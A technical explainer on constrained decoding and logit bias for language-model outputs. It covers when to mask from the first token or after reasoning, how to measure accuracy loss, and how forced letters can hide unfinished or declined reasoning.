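Choosing a sentiment label or a product category takes little reasoning, so it is reasonable to restrict the output to the allowed labels from the first token if the model usually answers with one of them anyway. For arithmetic, logic or a comparison of two long responses, it is safer to let the model write out its reasoning first and constrain only the final answer.

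Masking from the start can also be worthwhile when a program must be able to read every reply, but it won't correct the contents. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without masks, 78.6% to 92.9% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the model, and masks raised this to 100% for every model. They fixed values of the wrong data type but did not eliminate failures on tasks such as multi-step function calls.

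A developer can measure how much constraints reduce accuracy by running a few hundred real requests in four ways: in free text, with the format requested in the prompt, with that same prompt plus a mask, and with a draft written before the mask is applied. Scoring each run twice, once with strict parsing and once by content, separates unreadable answers from wrong ones. The test has to use the production model and format, as GPT-5.4-nano's results in JSON and XML show.

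### One letter after the reasoning

To force a letter this way, a developer first asks about cars without bias and lets the model finish its reply. The developer then sends a second request that contains the question and the reply, asks for one letter, and puts an equal bias of 100 on "A" and "B". If the reply ended "The answer is B", nearly all the probability should already be on "B", so the bias takes almost none away from other tokens. This avoids the mismatch in the earlier example between the first token and the finished replies.

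In that example, though, 68% of the finished replies choose neither letter, and the second request returns a letter for those as well. If they split evenly, the final count is about 40% "A" and 60% "B". The permitted mass in the second request may not reveal how many replies chose neither, because a model can easily supply a letter when asked, even after writing "It depends on the city". Permitting "Neither" should work better here than at the first token, since the model has already written its reasons for not choosing, but the developer still has to read some of the drafts to check whether it does.

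Reasoning models already write their own draft, so the mask only needs to cover the visible answer. When Lee and colleagues turned on reasoning in the six open models, most of the loss from formatting disappeared, although accuracy got significantly worse in 11 of 72 combinations. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved 63.2% of the competition problems when it answered freely, but only 51.2% when a mask applied after the reasoning. Accuracy was 62.6% when a second model of the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned the first model's draft into the structured answer. Reddy and colleagues blame the late mask, but they changed both the procedure and the model that wrote the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

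Applying a mask after the reasoning can also hide the fact that the reasoning never reached a conclusion. If the model runs out of tokens halfway through a calculation, or its reasoning ends by rejecting both options, the mask will still force an "A" or "B" in the usual format. If the service hides the reasoning, the developer may be unable to tell these answers from the ones the model worked out. Developers can identify the unfinished cases by recording whether the reasoning hit its length limit, and can occasionally send a request without the mask to see how often the model would have declined to pick a letter.
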